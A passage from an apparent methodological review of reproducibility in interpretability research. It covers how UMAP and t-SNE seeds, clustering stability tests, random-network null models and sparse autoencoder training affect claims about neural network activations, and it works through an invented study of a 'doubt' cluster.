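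The ARI is also a poor measure of whether any single small cluster is stable, because large clusters contribute most of the pairs. In the invented study, suppose a second run puts all 140 "doubt" answers into the noise and changes nothing else. If the other 11 clusters are about equal in size and the 600 noise answers count as one group, the ARI is still about 0.84, which suggests fairly good agreement even though the researcher's main finding has disappeared.

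### Five runs on the same cells

Chen and colleagues measured how large such changes are in practice. They took 56,962 cells with 62 features each, mostly protein measurements, and prepared and saved the data once. They then ran UMAP five times without a fixed seed, using eight threads, and applied HDBSCAN with identical settings to each two-dimensional layout.

To compare the layouts, they measured the distances between 200,000 pairs of cells and calculated the rank correlation of these distances between runs. The median over the ten pairs of runs was 0.937, so the layouts looked broadly alike. The clusters agreed much less. The number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45, the median ARI was 0.611, and a median of 20.8 per cent of cells changed cluster.

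Chen and colleagues counted the changes by matching the clusters of two runs one to one so that as many cells as possible stayed in the same cluster. If a cluster of 1,000 cells split into 600 and 400, the 400 counted as changed. Between the first two runs, 16.3 per cent of all cells switched clusters and 3.5 per cent moved into or out of the noise. The data had no correct labels, so these figures measure disagreement between runs, not errors.

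They repeated the experiment with a fixed seed and with ibUMAP, their own variant of UMAP. ibUMAP replaces the random picks with an estimate of the repulsion from all points, and it moves every point at the same time.

| Version | Time for the projection | Correlation of distances | ARI | Assignments changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, no seed, eight threads | 15.4 s | 0.937 | 0.611 | 20.8% |
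| UMAP, seed 42, one thread | 49.1 s | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| ibUMAP, no seed, eight threads | 7.1 s | 0.999 | 0.601 | 22.0% |
| ibUMAP, seed 42, eight threads | 7.1 s | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

Distances between cells were almost perfectly correlated across the unseeded ibUMAP layouts, but the clusters changed as much as those of ordinary UMAP. A likely reason is that most pairs of cells are far apart, so the correlation mainly reflects the large-scale arrangement, whereas HDBSCAN depends on small gaps between neighbours, which are less stable. On 66 data sets of various kinds, two unseeded UMAP runs typically shared only about 69 per cent of each point's 15 nearest neighbours in the layout.

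The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because the unseeded runs also differed in thread timing and each one rebuilt the neighbour graph and the starting layout. It also covers only one data set, and its minimum cluster size of 10 is very small for almost 57,000 cells, which may have produced many fragile clusters. Most importantly for interpretability research, the data came from cells rather than neural network activations.

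### Three seeds on text, and many runs on 31 data sets

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, wanted to sort 618 descriptions of errors in AI-written medical notes into types. They turned each description into a vector with a text-embedding model, reduced the vectors to 15 dimensions with UMAP on a single thread, and clustered the result with HDBSCAN. When they changed only the seed, they got 17 clusters with seed 42, 20 with seed 43 and 21 with seed 44. The adjusted Rand indices (ARIs) between pairs of runs were 0.667, 0.707 and 0.808.

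Fox and colleagues describe in detail the 17 types found with seed 42, but they also report the counts from the other seeds and say that the number of types varies by a few. Readers can therefore treat the largest types as findings and the exact number as provisional.

Three seeds give only a rough idea of the range of results. After n seeds, the probability that the next one gives a result outside the range so far is at most 2/(n + 1), which is 50 per cent for three seeds and about 10 per cent for 20.

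How much UMAP layouts vary between runs depends heavily on the data. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP with default settings on 31 data sets, 1,000 times each for those with fewer than 100,000 points and 10 or 100 times for larger ones. They aligned each layout with the first and measured how far apart corresponding points remained. Some data sets gave nearly the same layout every time, while others varied a great deal. On an artificial set of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts using the same data and settings could count different numbers of clusters.

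Nylund and colleagues propose aligning many layouts and plotting the median position of each point, so that the analyst doesn't have to pick one run. On most measures of quality, the median layouts did about as well as individual ones. But runs sometimes agree closely on patterns that are only noise, so little variation between runs doesn't prove that a pattern is real.

These figures don't transfer directly to a language model's activations, so the safest figure for a study of activations is one measured on its own data. Fox and colleagues used vectors from a text-embedding model, which are closer to activations than cell data are because they also come from a neural network. But developers train such models to place similar texts close together, which may produce clearer groups than a middle layer of an ordinary language model. *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and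 Dimensionality Reductions* (Atzberger, Cech and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful design for measuring the seed's effect on text. The study compared layouts that differed only in the seed, and separately compared layouts that differed in one setting or came from slightly altered data. Its vectors included some from BERT-type models, but it compared the positions of points, not the clusters that an algorithm would find in them.

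### What a recorded seed repeats

Another team can use the recorded seed, the saved activations and the code to reproduce the 12 clusters in the invented study. But any single seed, including the popular 42, gives only one of the layouts UMAP could have produced, and reproducing that layout doesn't show whether it is typical.

The *UMAP Reproducibility* page in the manual for umap-learn, the standard Python version of UMAP, quotes Vito Zanotelli's remark that "setting a random seed is like signing a waiver". In his comparison, the analyst declares that they know the algorithm is random and have done enough tests to confirm that their main conclusions don't depend on the randomness. Many analysts set a seed without doing those tests.

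A recorded seed is also less useful if every step in the script shares one random number generator. Suppose the same generator first chooses the 2,000 questions and then supplies UMAP's random numbers. Changing the seed would change both the sample and the layout, so the researcher couldn't separate the two effects. Adding another random step before UMAP would change the layout even if the seed stayed the same. Giving each step its own seed avoids both problems.

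Fixing the seed in umap-learn makes it slower, because the software then turns off the multithreading that would make results unrepeatable. In the experiment on cells, the median time for a projection rose from 15.4 to 49.1 seconds. On 66 data sets, the seeded runs typically took about 1.7 times as long as the unseeded ones. In the manual's example, which uses 70,000 images of handwritten digits, the time rose from 65 seconds to almost two minutes. ibUMAP avoids the delay because its result doesn't depend on the order in which threads finish, but its layouts preserved the cells' original neighbours slightly less well.

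In other versions of UMAP, a fixed seed may not be enough to make a run repeatable. In *ScaleMAP*, Poorna and Cicerone (2026) gave each of five runs its own seed but kept multithreading on. They note that the seeds don't make the runs exactly repeatable, so the differences between the runs reflect both the seeds and thread timing.

Chen and colleagues found a rarer failure in cuML, which runs UMAP on graphics cards. With the seed fixed at 42, five runs gave identical layouts on 70 of 71 data sets. On the other data set, which contained three million word vectors, the first run differed from the other four, even though the machine and settings were the same. A researcher can detect such failures by running the analysis twice and comparing the output files. Even if the files match, another computer or software version may give a different layout.

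### Recording, sweeping and choosing seeds

Recording a seed makes one run repeatable. Researchers can test whether a finding depends on the seed by sweeping seeds, which means running the same analysis with many seeds and reporting how the results vary. If they publish the full list of seeds, others can repeat every run in the sweep.

Running UMAP with 20 seeds, one after another, on a data set as large as the cell data would take about 16 minutes at 49 seconds per run. The runs are independent, so eight processor cores could run eight seeds at a time and finish in a few minutes. The 2,000 answers in the invented study should take even less time.

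Choosing a favourable seed is a form of double dipping. Suppose the share of wrong answers in the "doubt" cluster averages 29 per cent across seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the variation is roughly normal, the highest share from 20 runs will average about 32.7 per cent. A researcher who tries 20 seeds and publishes only the run with the highest share overstates the result. Recording the seed doesn't correct this, because anyone who repeats the run will get the same inflated figure.

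The researcher might change the seed without looking at the error rate, stopping when the "doubt" cluster stands apart in the picture, and see this as improving a figure. The choice still affects which answers belong to the cluster, and readers will assume the clean separation is typical. If the researcher freezes the chosen projection and tests it on new answers, the new error rate is free of this bias. But the test evaluates only the rule from that one run and doesn't show that UMAP would normally find such a cluster.

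Keeping the best of ten k-means starts is different, because the researcher keeps the result with the lowest value of the total that k-means minimizes. That total doesn't depend on whether the clusters support the researcher's claim, and anyone who follows the same rule will choose the same way. For UMAP, the researcher can also set a neutral rule in advance, such as showing the run whose clusters have the highest median ARI with those of the other runs.

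### Reporting a sweep for the invented study

Suppose the original run used seed 42. The researcher keeps the same 2,000 activations and all other settings, and chooses seeds 1 to 20 before looking at any results. For each seed, the researcher runs UMAP on one thread, followed by HDBSCAN.

The researcher also needs a rule for recognising the "doubt" cluster in a new run. One option is to measure the overlap between the original cluster and each new one, which is the number of answers in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. If the original cluster has 140 answers, a new one has 150, and they share 110, the overlap is 110/180, or 0.61. Requiring an overlap above 0.5 ensures that at most one cluster in each run can match the original.

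The results might look like this:

| Result | Original run | 20 new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 12 | Median 13, range 10 to 16 |
| Answers labelled as noise | 30% | Range 26% to 36% |
| ARI with the original run | – | Median 0.63, range 0.51 to 0.78 |
| Runs with a matching "doubt" cluster | – | 15 of 20 |
| Size of the matching cluster | 140 | Range 105 to 190 |
| Wrong answers in the matching cluster | 33% | Median 30%, range 27% to 34% |

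The researcher should explain what happened to the "doubt" answers in the five runs without a match. Perhaps they joined a larger cluster of long answers in three runs and were mostly labeled noise in the other two. A merger suggests that the group's boundary is uncertain. If the answers were labeled noise, they may never have formed a dense group.

With 15 matches in 20 runs, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of a match with another seed is about 53 to 89 per cent. This interval is valid because each seed gives an independent draw. The 20 runs also form 190 pairs, but the 190 ARIs between them aren't independent measurements, because each run appears in 19 pairs.

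After the sweep, the researcher should no longer claim that the model's activations form 12 clusters. The researcher could instead report that a group of hedged answers appeared as a separate cluster in 15 of 20 further runs, with an error rate between 27 and 34 per cent, and list the answers that were in the cluster nearly every time. The original figure of 33 per cent is near the top of the range, so the median of 30 per cent describes these data better.

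More seeds can't make up for a small sample. If the seed and the choice of questions affect the error rate independently, the variance of its average over S seeds is

σ²_sample + σ²_seed / S

For 140 answers with an error rate of 30 per cent, σ_sample is about 3.9 percentage points. If σ_seed is 2 points, the standard error is 4.4 points with one seed and 3.9 points with 20, and more seeds can't reduce it below σ_sample. All 20 runs use the same 2,000 answers, so 20 small p-values don't count as 20 separate replications.

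Before testing the cluster on new questions, the researcher has to choose one run to freeze, and can pick the one with the highest median ARI. Placing new answers in the frozen layout also involves random repulsion, so the researcher needs to record the seed for this step and repeat it with a few others. If 10 of the 150 new answers in the "doubt" cluster move in or out of it depending on the seed, the researcher can report the error rate with and without them.

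## Why a stable pattern can still be false

If the "doubt" cluster in the invented study had appeared under all 20 new seeds instead of 15, the sweep would still have ruled out only the luck of a particular seed. The cluster might not be in the data at all, because UMAP may distort these activations in the same way every time. Even a cluster that is in the data may not be something the model learned. The 2,000 answers may contain an accidental clump, or the cluster may reflect the words in the answers, which would leave similar traces in a network that had learned nothing.

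### The same false picture a thousand times

In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP 1,000 times on points from a single round normal distribution in three dimensions. This distribution is densest at its centre and thins out evenly, with no groups. The runs agreed so closely that the median of all 1,000 layouts looked almost identical to a single layout. Yet the layouts contained dense and sparse areas that the distribution doesn't have.

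These areas probably come from the sample. A region that should contain ten points on average will, by chance, contain 15 or more about 8 per cent of the time and five or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. These accidental clumps and gaps affect UMAP's graph of neighbours, which is nearly the same in every run.

The result of a run with seed s can be written as

r_s = t + b + e_s

where t is the true value, b is the error that all runs share, and e_s is the error specific to that seed. The difference between two runs is e_s − e_s′, because t and b cancel. Variation between seeds therefore carries no information about b, and averaging 1,000 runs can give a very precise estimate of the wrong value.

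The researcher has to change the data to expose the part of b that comes from the sample. Nylund and colleagues tried adding random noise to the points and running UMAP on random subsamples. Across 31 data sets, noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced overfitting with little effect on the usual quality measures. Subsampling and larger amounts of noise produced layouts that preserved close neighbours less well but scored better on several measures of large-scale arrangement. Noise can also damage some kinds of data, such as vectors of zeros and ones, which subsampling leaves intact.

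Researchers have no general rule for how much to change the data when they test stability. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, warns that a large change can destroy the structure the researcher is looking for, while a small one makes any result look stable. If the researcher repeatedly draws 90 per cent of the 2,000 answers, an accidental clump of 140 will keep about 126 members each time and will probably reappear. Drawing half the answers is a harder test because only about 70 members remain, but a real group of 140 might then also fall below the minimum cluster size. New answers are a better test than any subsample because they don't contain the old accident. However, an error that the method makes on every sample, such as the k-means boundary through the middle of a normal distribution, will appear in the new answers too.

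A projection's settings affect how much noise it reproduces. In *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, Lin and Fukuyama (2024) simulated two interlocked circles of 250 points each, placed them in ten dimensions and added noise. They ran t-SNE 40 times at each of many perplexities (the perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours t-SNE considers for each point). The layout that best preserved neighbours in the noisy data used a perplexity of 40, but the one that best preserved neighbours on the original circles used 80, and only that one separated the circles. They conclude that the values usually recommended for both t-SNE and UMAP are too small and fit noise.

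Researchers with real data don't know the noise-free structure. Lin and Fukuyama used the leading principal components as a stand-in, and the best perplexity then depended on how many they kept. For one set of 5,000 cells, it was 110 with five components and 65 with eight. The recommendation to consider larger neighbourhoods seems sound, but the method doesn't give one correct value.

### Why t-SNE can't show how separate clusters are

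Even with a perfect sample, a projection can discard the information that a claim depends on. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that strongly separated and barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same t-SNE plot.

For each point i, t-SNE converts the distances to other points into shares that add up to 1. The share for point j is

p_j|i = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

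t-SNE sets σ_i so that the shares have the perplexity the analyst chose. It then averages the shares in the two directions for each pair of points and searches for a layout that matches these averages. It doesn't use the original distances after computing the shares.

Adding a constant C to every squared distance between different points multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C/2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the shares, the choice of σ_i and the possible layouts stay the same.

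Suppose four points form two pairs, with points 1 unit apart within a pair and 3 units apart across pairs. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives another arrangement that is possible in three dimensions.

| | Original points | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a pair | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between pairs | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a pair | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between pairs | 3 | 10.44 |
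| Share for a point's partner (with σ² = 2) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The silhouette score measures how well separated clusters are. For each point, it takes its average distance to points in the nearest other cluster, subtracts its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and divides by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means clear separation, and a score near 0 means almost none. In the second arrangement, points in different pairs are only 4 per cent further apart than points in the same pair, but t-SNE treats the two arrangements identically.

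The general theorem applies to any data set with a defined silhouette score and more than one point in each cluster. For any factor between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" data set whose score is the original score multiplied by that factor, and whose possible t-SNE layouts are the same as the original's at every perplexity. If t-SNE starts from random positions, each seed gives the same picture for both data sets, so running more seeds cannot help a researcher tell them apart.

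Bergam and colleagues built an impostor for a well-known dataset of 2,638 cells with 50 measurements each. Its t-SNE picture was hard to distinguish from the original's, although its clusters were far less separate. They also proved the converse, that almost identical data can give completely different pictures. When they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1 per cent, t-SNE produced strikingly different layouts. Points in many dimensions are often nearly equidistant, so this case may matter for activations.

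The constant that cancels out in t-SNE is sometimes just noise. Independent noise with variance s² in each of D dimensions adds about 2Ds² to the squared distance between any two points. Because this shared increase cancels out, t-SNE can reveal real groups that the noise has made hard to see in the raw distances. The impostor data also keep the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours. Two islands in a t-SNE plot may therefore reflect a real difference, but the width of the gap is not evidence that the groups are far apart.

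### What carries over to UMAP

The theorems don't cover UMAP, which calculates its weights differently. Its formula from the previous section, exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i)/σ_i), uses the unsquared distance d_ij and subtracts ρ_i, the distance to the nearest neighbour. Adding a constant to all squared distances therefore changes the weights somewhat. But adding a constant to the unsquared distances increases d_ij and ρ_i equally and leaves the weights unchanged, so UMAP also discards a similar kind of information.

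Preliminary experiments by Bergam and colleagues on a few data sets support the same conclusion. UMAP gave similar pictures for the cell data and the impostor, although the clusters changed position. It was also very unstable when the points were nearly equal distances apart. The exact result for t-SNE no longer holds if the data are first reduced with PCA, as many analysts do, but data sets with very different degrees of separation still gave similar pictures.

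Exaggerated gaps between clusters can mislead readers about important questions. Nylund and colleagues describe a UMAP plot of volunteers' genomes, coloured by self-reported race. Critics objected that its neat clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

A seed sweep also can't show how much a picture depends on a few unusual points, because those points are present in every run. Bergam and colleagues tested this dependence on a language model's vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding about 220 points, placed to be near neighbours of many articles, could halve the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE picture. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not blur the topics, but t-SNE generally draws outliers close to the other points, so a reader may not notice them. A single badly placed point did less harm in UMAP than in t-SNE, though several could change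 the clusters' shapes.

The researcher in the invented study should therefore measure separation among the original activations, which have 4,096 entries each. If "doubt" answers are on average 50 units from one another and 52 from the nearest other cluster, the silhouette score is about 0.04, even if the picture shows a wide gap. The researcher could then no longer cite the gap as evidence of a sharp boundary. The group could still be real, though, because noise in thousands of dimensions also lowers the score.

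### Jumps in the map

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, explain how a layout can have gaps that the data don't. They move one input while keeping the rest of the layout fixed, which is an approximation because adding a point also moves the others slightly. In their tests with 1,000 to 5,000 points, deleting one point changed the layout by about 3 to 7 per cent.

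In one experiment, researchers ran t-SNE on 500 points drawn from two overlapping groups. They then moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Between 47 and 48 per cent of the way along, its position in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other. Two separate positions fitted the point about equally well, so a tiny change in the input changed which one fitted better. Almost no points could land between the clusters, so the overlapping groups looked distinct. In the same way, an answer with moderate doubt could end up deep inside the "doubt" cluster.

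A second kind of jump appeared at low perplexity. The extra point got stuck in one small valley after another, and the layout broke into many small clusters at arbitrary places. Other methods in this family, which includes UMAP, showed similar patterns.

Liu and colleagues offer two scores for detecting misleading clusters in t-SNE plots. The perturbation score measures how far a point moves in the plot after a moderate change to its input, and a high score means the point may not belong to its cluster. The singularity score measures sensitivity to a very small change, and high scores scattered across the plot suggest that small clusters are spurious. In a test on image data, t-SNE had placed some images of textures inside clusters of deer, trucks and cars. The perturbation score ranked the misplaced images above the others with an average AUC of 0.75 for the three clusters, which is useful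 but far from reliable.

These scores can show a researcher which parts of a picture to distrust. They require just one projection and no labels, but they evaluate only the projection, so a cluster that scores well could still be an accident of the sample.

### Stable clusters in the wrong number

The problem also occurs without the projection. Many analysts choose the number of clusters by running the algorithm on perturbed data and keeping the number that gives the most consistent results. Von Luxburg reviewed the theory behind this method and found that k-means can give perfectly stable results with the wrong number of clusters.

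Suppose the data form three equal groups, tightly packed around 0, 3 and 10 on a line, and an analyst runs k-means with two clusters. Joining the first two groups gives an average squared distance to the cluster centre of about 1.5, while joining the last two gives about 8.2. If k-means finds the best solution, it will therefore join the first two groups in every reasonably large sample. The analyst will see complete stability and may report two clusters, although there are three.

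If the groups lie at 0, 5 and 10 instead, the two ways of joining them are equally good. Small differences between samples then decide the result, so the clustering is unstable. Both cases have the same number of groups, but only the first has one solution that is clearly better than the others. Von Luxburg traces much of the instability to this kind of symmetry. Asking for too many clusters can also give stable results, if one group is so large that splitting it is always the best option.

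Mourer (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, proposes that a clustering should be stable and also that none of its clusters should divide stably. In the example with groups at 0, 3 and 10, this second condition would expose the merged cluster, because it splits stably into the groups at 0 and 3. The condition might not detect the single elongated cloud that can also give a high prediction strength, so the analyst still needs to compare the result with unclustered data.

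Von Luxburg describes a comparison in which the analyst creates data without clusters, runs the same procedure on it, and compares the stability scores. Shuffling each neuron's column separately is a simple way to create such data, but it also removes the correlations between neurons. Drawing points from a single normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations would be a stricter comparison because it preserves them.

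### A network that has learned nothing

Even real structure in the activations may not result from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the scan of a dead salmon, examines what standard analyses find in networks with random weights.

In one demonstration, the researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. They calculated principal components at every layer and correlated them with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, which requires a correlation of about 0.11 with 300 sentences. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction.

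They also trained a linear probe to predict sentiment from the activations. Under cross-validation, it did better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss because the probe succeeded on sentences that were not used to fit it.

The reason is that random weights preserve a lot of information about words. A network with random weights still assigns every token a vector, and the same token gets the same vector each time. If r_w is the vector for word w and f_w is the word's share of the sentence, the average input vector is Σ f_w r_w. A probe with weights u then calculates

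u · Σ f_w r_w = Σ f_w (u · r_w)

which amounts to giving each word its own score and adding them up. The probe can learn negative scores for words such as "boring" and positive ones for words such as "wonderful". Later layers mix and distort the vectors, but much of the information survives.

The held-out accuracy is therefore real, and it would probably persist with new film reviews. But the claim that BERT had learned about sentiment would be false, because this BERT had learned nothing. The probe had learned which words go with positive reviews. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Here, the measurement shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations, while the claim is that the network computes sentiment.

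### Testing against random networks

The paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. The researcher chooses a statistic T, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculates it for the trained network. They then give the same architecture new random weights B times, repeat the whole analysis for each version, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

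The added 1s count the trained network as one of the B + 1 networks, so p can never be zero.

In the invented study, the random networks couldn't answer questions, so the researcher would feed them the trained model's 2,000 answers. For each of 99 random networks, they would record activations at the same layer and token, run UMAP and HDBSCAN, and note the highest share of wrong answers in any cluster of at least 100 answers. Suppose the "doubt" cluster has the highest share in the trained model, at 33 per cent, and 11 random networks reach 33 per cent or more. Then p = (11 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.12. The wording of the answers could explain the result, perhaps because answers with "I think" cluster together even in a random network. The comparison also accounts for the search across clusters, because the researcher repeats that search in every random network.

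*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests.

- For sentiment, probes on 1,000 sentences beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT. At no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on 20 random versions, though the advantage over the random versions grew in later layers.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT remained significantly better than the random versions.
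- For the locations of places, the researchers kept the trained word vectors of a small language model called Pythia-160m and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors already contained some geographical information, but by the final layers the trained model was clearly better than the random versions.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, the p-value rises to 0.095. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training made no difference, especially as the trained network was starting to outperform the random ones in the later layers. To correct for testing 12 layers, a researcher would need a p-value of about 0.004, which requires at least 239 random networks. For a large model, most of the computation goes into running the prompts and fitting the analysis that many times.

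### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The comparison also raises doubts about SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave the trained models fresh random noise in place of every token's vector, so that no word had a consistent representation.

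The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then had to use it to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control was near chance. Random versions of the smaller models scored lower than the trained ones, so the measure did detect a difference there.

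Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same short list of active features, so an SAE may still recover it. Real layers do more than multiply, however. Toy experiments suggested that random networks can also make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

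The features in trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if a feature responds to one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. It rose in the later layers of trained models, so features there depended less on particular words, but it tended to stay low in random models. Even an untrained network can have a feature that is active only on the word "river", and such a feature is easy to explain and gets a high score.

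They state that SAEs may still capture things in trained models that random models lack, and they cite two studies that support this. In a study of one-layer language models, explanation scores did separate trained from random networks. In the other study, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Their own finding concerns average scores, so a researcher with a high average score should check how many features respond to more than single words.

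Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They used activations from trained models but fixed the SAE's encoder or decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random start. These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones in interpretability scores (0.87 against 0.90) and in how well single features identified concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They did slightly better at targeted edits of the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). Training could still adapt part of each SAE, so the result doesn't mean that a completely random SAE would do as well.

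Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data so that they could check the features directly. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Four kinds of SAE all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The fourth found 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and get good scores while missing most of the true features, at least on data of this form.

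### Which null model to use

A network with random weights is one of several null models. Each keeps some features of the original case and removes others, so each supports a different conclusion.

| Null model | What stays the same | What a better result than the null supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The activations have some relation to the labels |
| Random direction with the activations' covariance | The usual spread of activations | This direction has more effect than a typical one |
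| Random weights throughout | The prompts and the architecture | Training contributed to the pattern |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | The prompts, the architecture and the word vectors | Training the layers added to what the word vectors contain |
| Network trained on another task | The architecture and the general effects of training | Training on this task contributed |
| SAE with fixed random parts | The trained model's activations | Full training of the SAE improved its features |

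Shuffling labels is often too easy a test. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physical equations, whose activations vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across space and time destroys their smoothness, and every concept passed that test easily. The researchers instead compared each network with five untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, and required its result to exceed the 95th percentile of theirs.

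*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, and it combines two nulls. The first uses a random direction with matching covariance to test whether any typical direction would change the output as much. The second shuffles the labels before fitting to test whether the fitting procedure alone would produce the effect.

Critics also object to random networks as a baseline, partly because they differ from trained networks in too many ways. Almost any training might make a network outperform them, so outperforming them is little evidence for a specific concept such as doubt. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with human brain responses, uses random networks only to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, tokenisation and fitted readout. It mainly compares models trained on stories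 with models trained on code, because both went through the same training procedure and evaluation.

Results also depend on how the researcher randomises the weights. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights matched in size to the trained weights resembled the trained networks more than the original untrained networks did. Trying several kinds of random network and reporting only the one that looks worst makes the test easier to pass.

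A match with a random network can also be overinterpreted. If both networks carry information about the word "possibly", the match undermines the claim that training created the pattern. It doesn't refute the claim that the information is present, and the trained network may still use it to decide what to write next. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* reports that tests with randomised models rank methods for explaining a network's individual outputs differently from measures of how faithful the explanations are. It warns against using randomisation as the main criterion for choosing a method. Intervening on the trained model would give better evidence of whether it uses the information.

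### When several explanations fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such false positives "a low bar". It argues more broadly that many questions in interpretability are not identifiable, in the statistical sense that the available observations would not determine a single answer even with unlimited data.

The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network. A researcher defines the task by specifying which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the smallest average error, ignoring differences that don't matter. If several incompatible explanations share the smallest error, testing more prompts won't distinguish between them.

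The paper distinguishes two causes, underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification mainly affects probes and SAEs, where many different fitted models can account for the same observations. For example, if two neurons always have identical values, a probe can put all its weight on either one and make the same predictions. Overdetermination mainly affects experiments that disable or replace parts of a network. If components A and B can each produce a correct answer alone, a description that contains only A works perfectly, and so does one that contains only B.

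A network may use two patterns, A and B, either of which is enough to explain its behavior. A search that examines A first and stops at the first sufficient explanation will then return A on every run, with every seed and on every new set of prompts. This result is repeatable and passes held-out tests, but the claim that the network relies on A alone is false.

For underspecification, the paper recommends narrowing the range of allowed explanations, for example by preferring simpler ones. For overdetermination, it recommends running more experiments on the network. Disabling component A or component B alone leaves the answer correct, but disabling both makes the network fail. These three experiments rule out the descriptions with only one component and support one in which either component is enough.

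It is less certain how widely the thesis applies. The paper cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, but it describes its own framework as tentative and leaves the question of which tasks are identifiable to future research. Some questions clearly are identifiable, such as how accurate a model is on a given set of tasks, or how much its output changes on average after a specified intervention. The difficulty arises when a researcher uses such a measurement to claim that one particular mechanism is behind it.

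## Seeds in learned features and circuits, compared with the analyst's other choices

Underspecification is easy to observe in SAEs. A researcher can train two SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed, and compare their features. Both may reconstruct the activations equally well, yet each may have many features that the other lacks. If the researcher in the invented study had used an SAE instead of clustering, they might have found a "doubt" feature with one seed but not another.

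### Why two runs learn different features

The seed determines the SAE's starting weights and sometimes the order of the training data. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and can settle in any of many local optima, much as k-means can. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the differences they measured to this.

When an SAE has too many or too few features, several solutions can be about equally good. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. It compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With 160 features for 80 true directions, the learned features matched the true ones at 0.95 on average, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each used its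 spare features differently. With 80 features for 800 true directions, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

Two runs can also find the same region of activation space but describe it with different directions. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span the same space as (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), but no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) simulated such a case in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They used 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane had about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run.

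Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. In ordinary training, the two can also drift apart. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, forced the inner product of the two to equal 1 for every feature, and their runs then agreed more closely.

### Matching features across runs

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers can pair each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other run, but then several features may share one partner. Paulo and Belrose instead use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose two runs have two features each, with these cosines:

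| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
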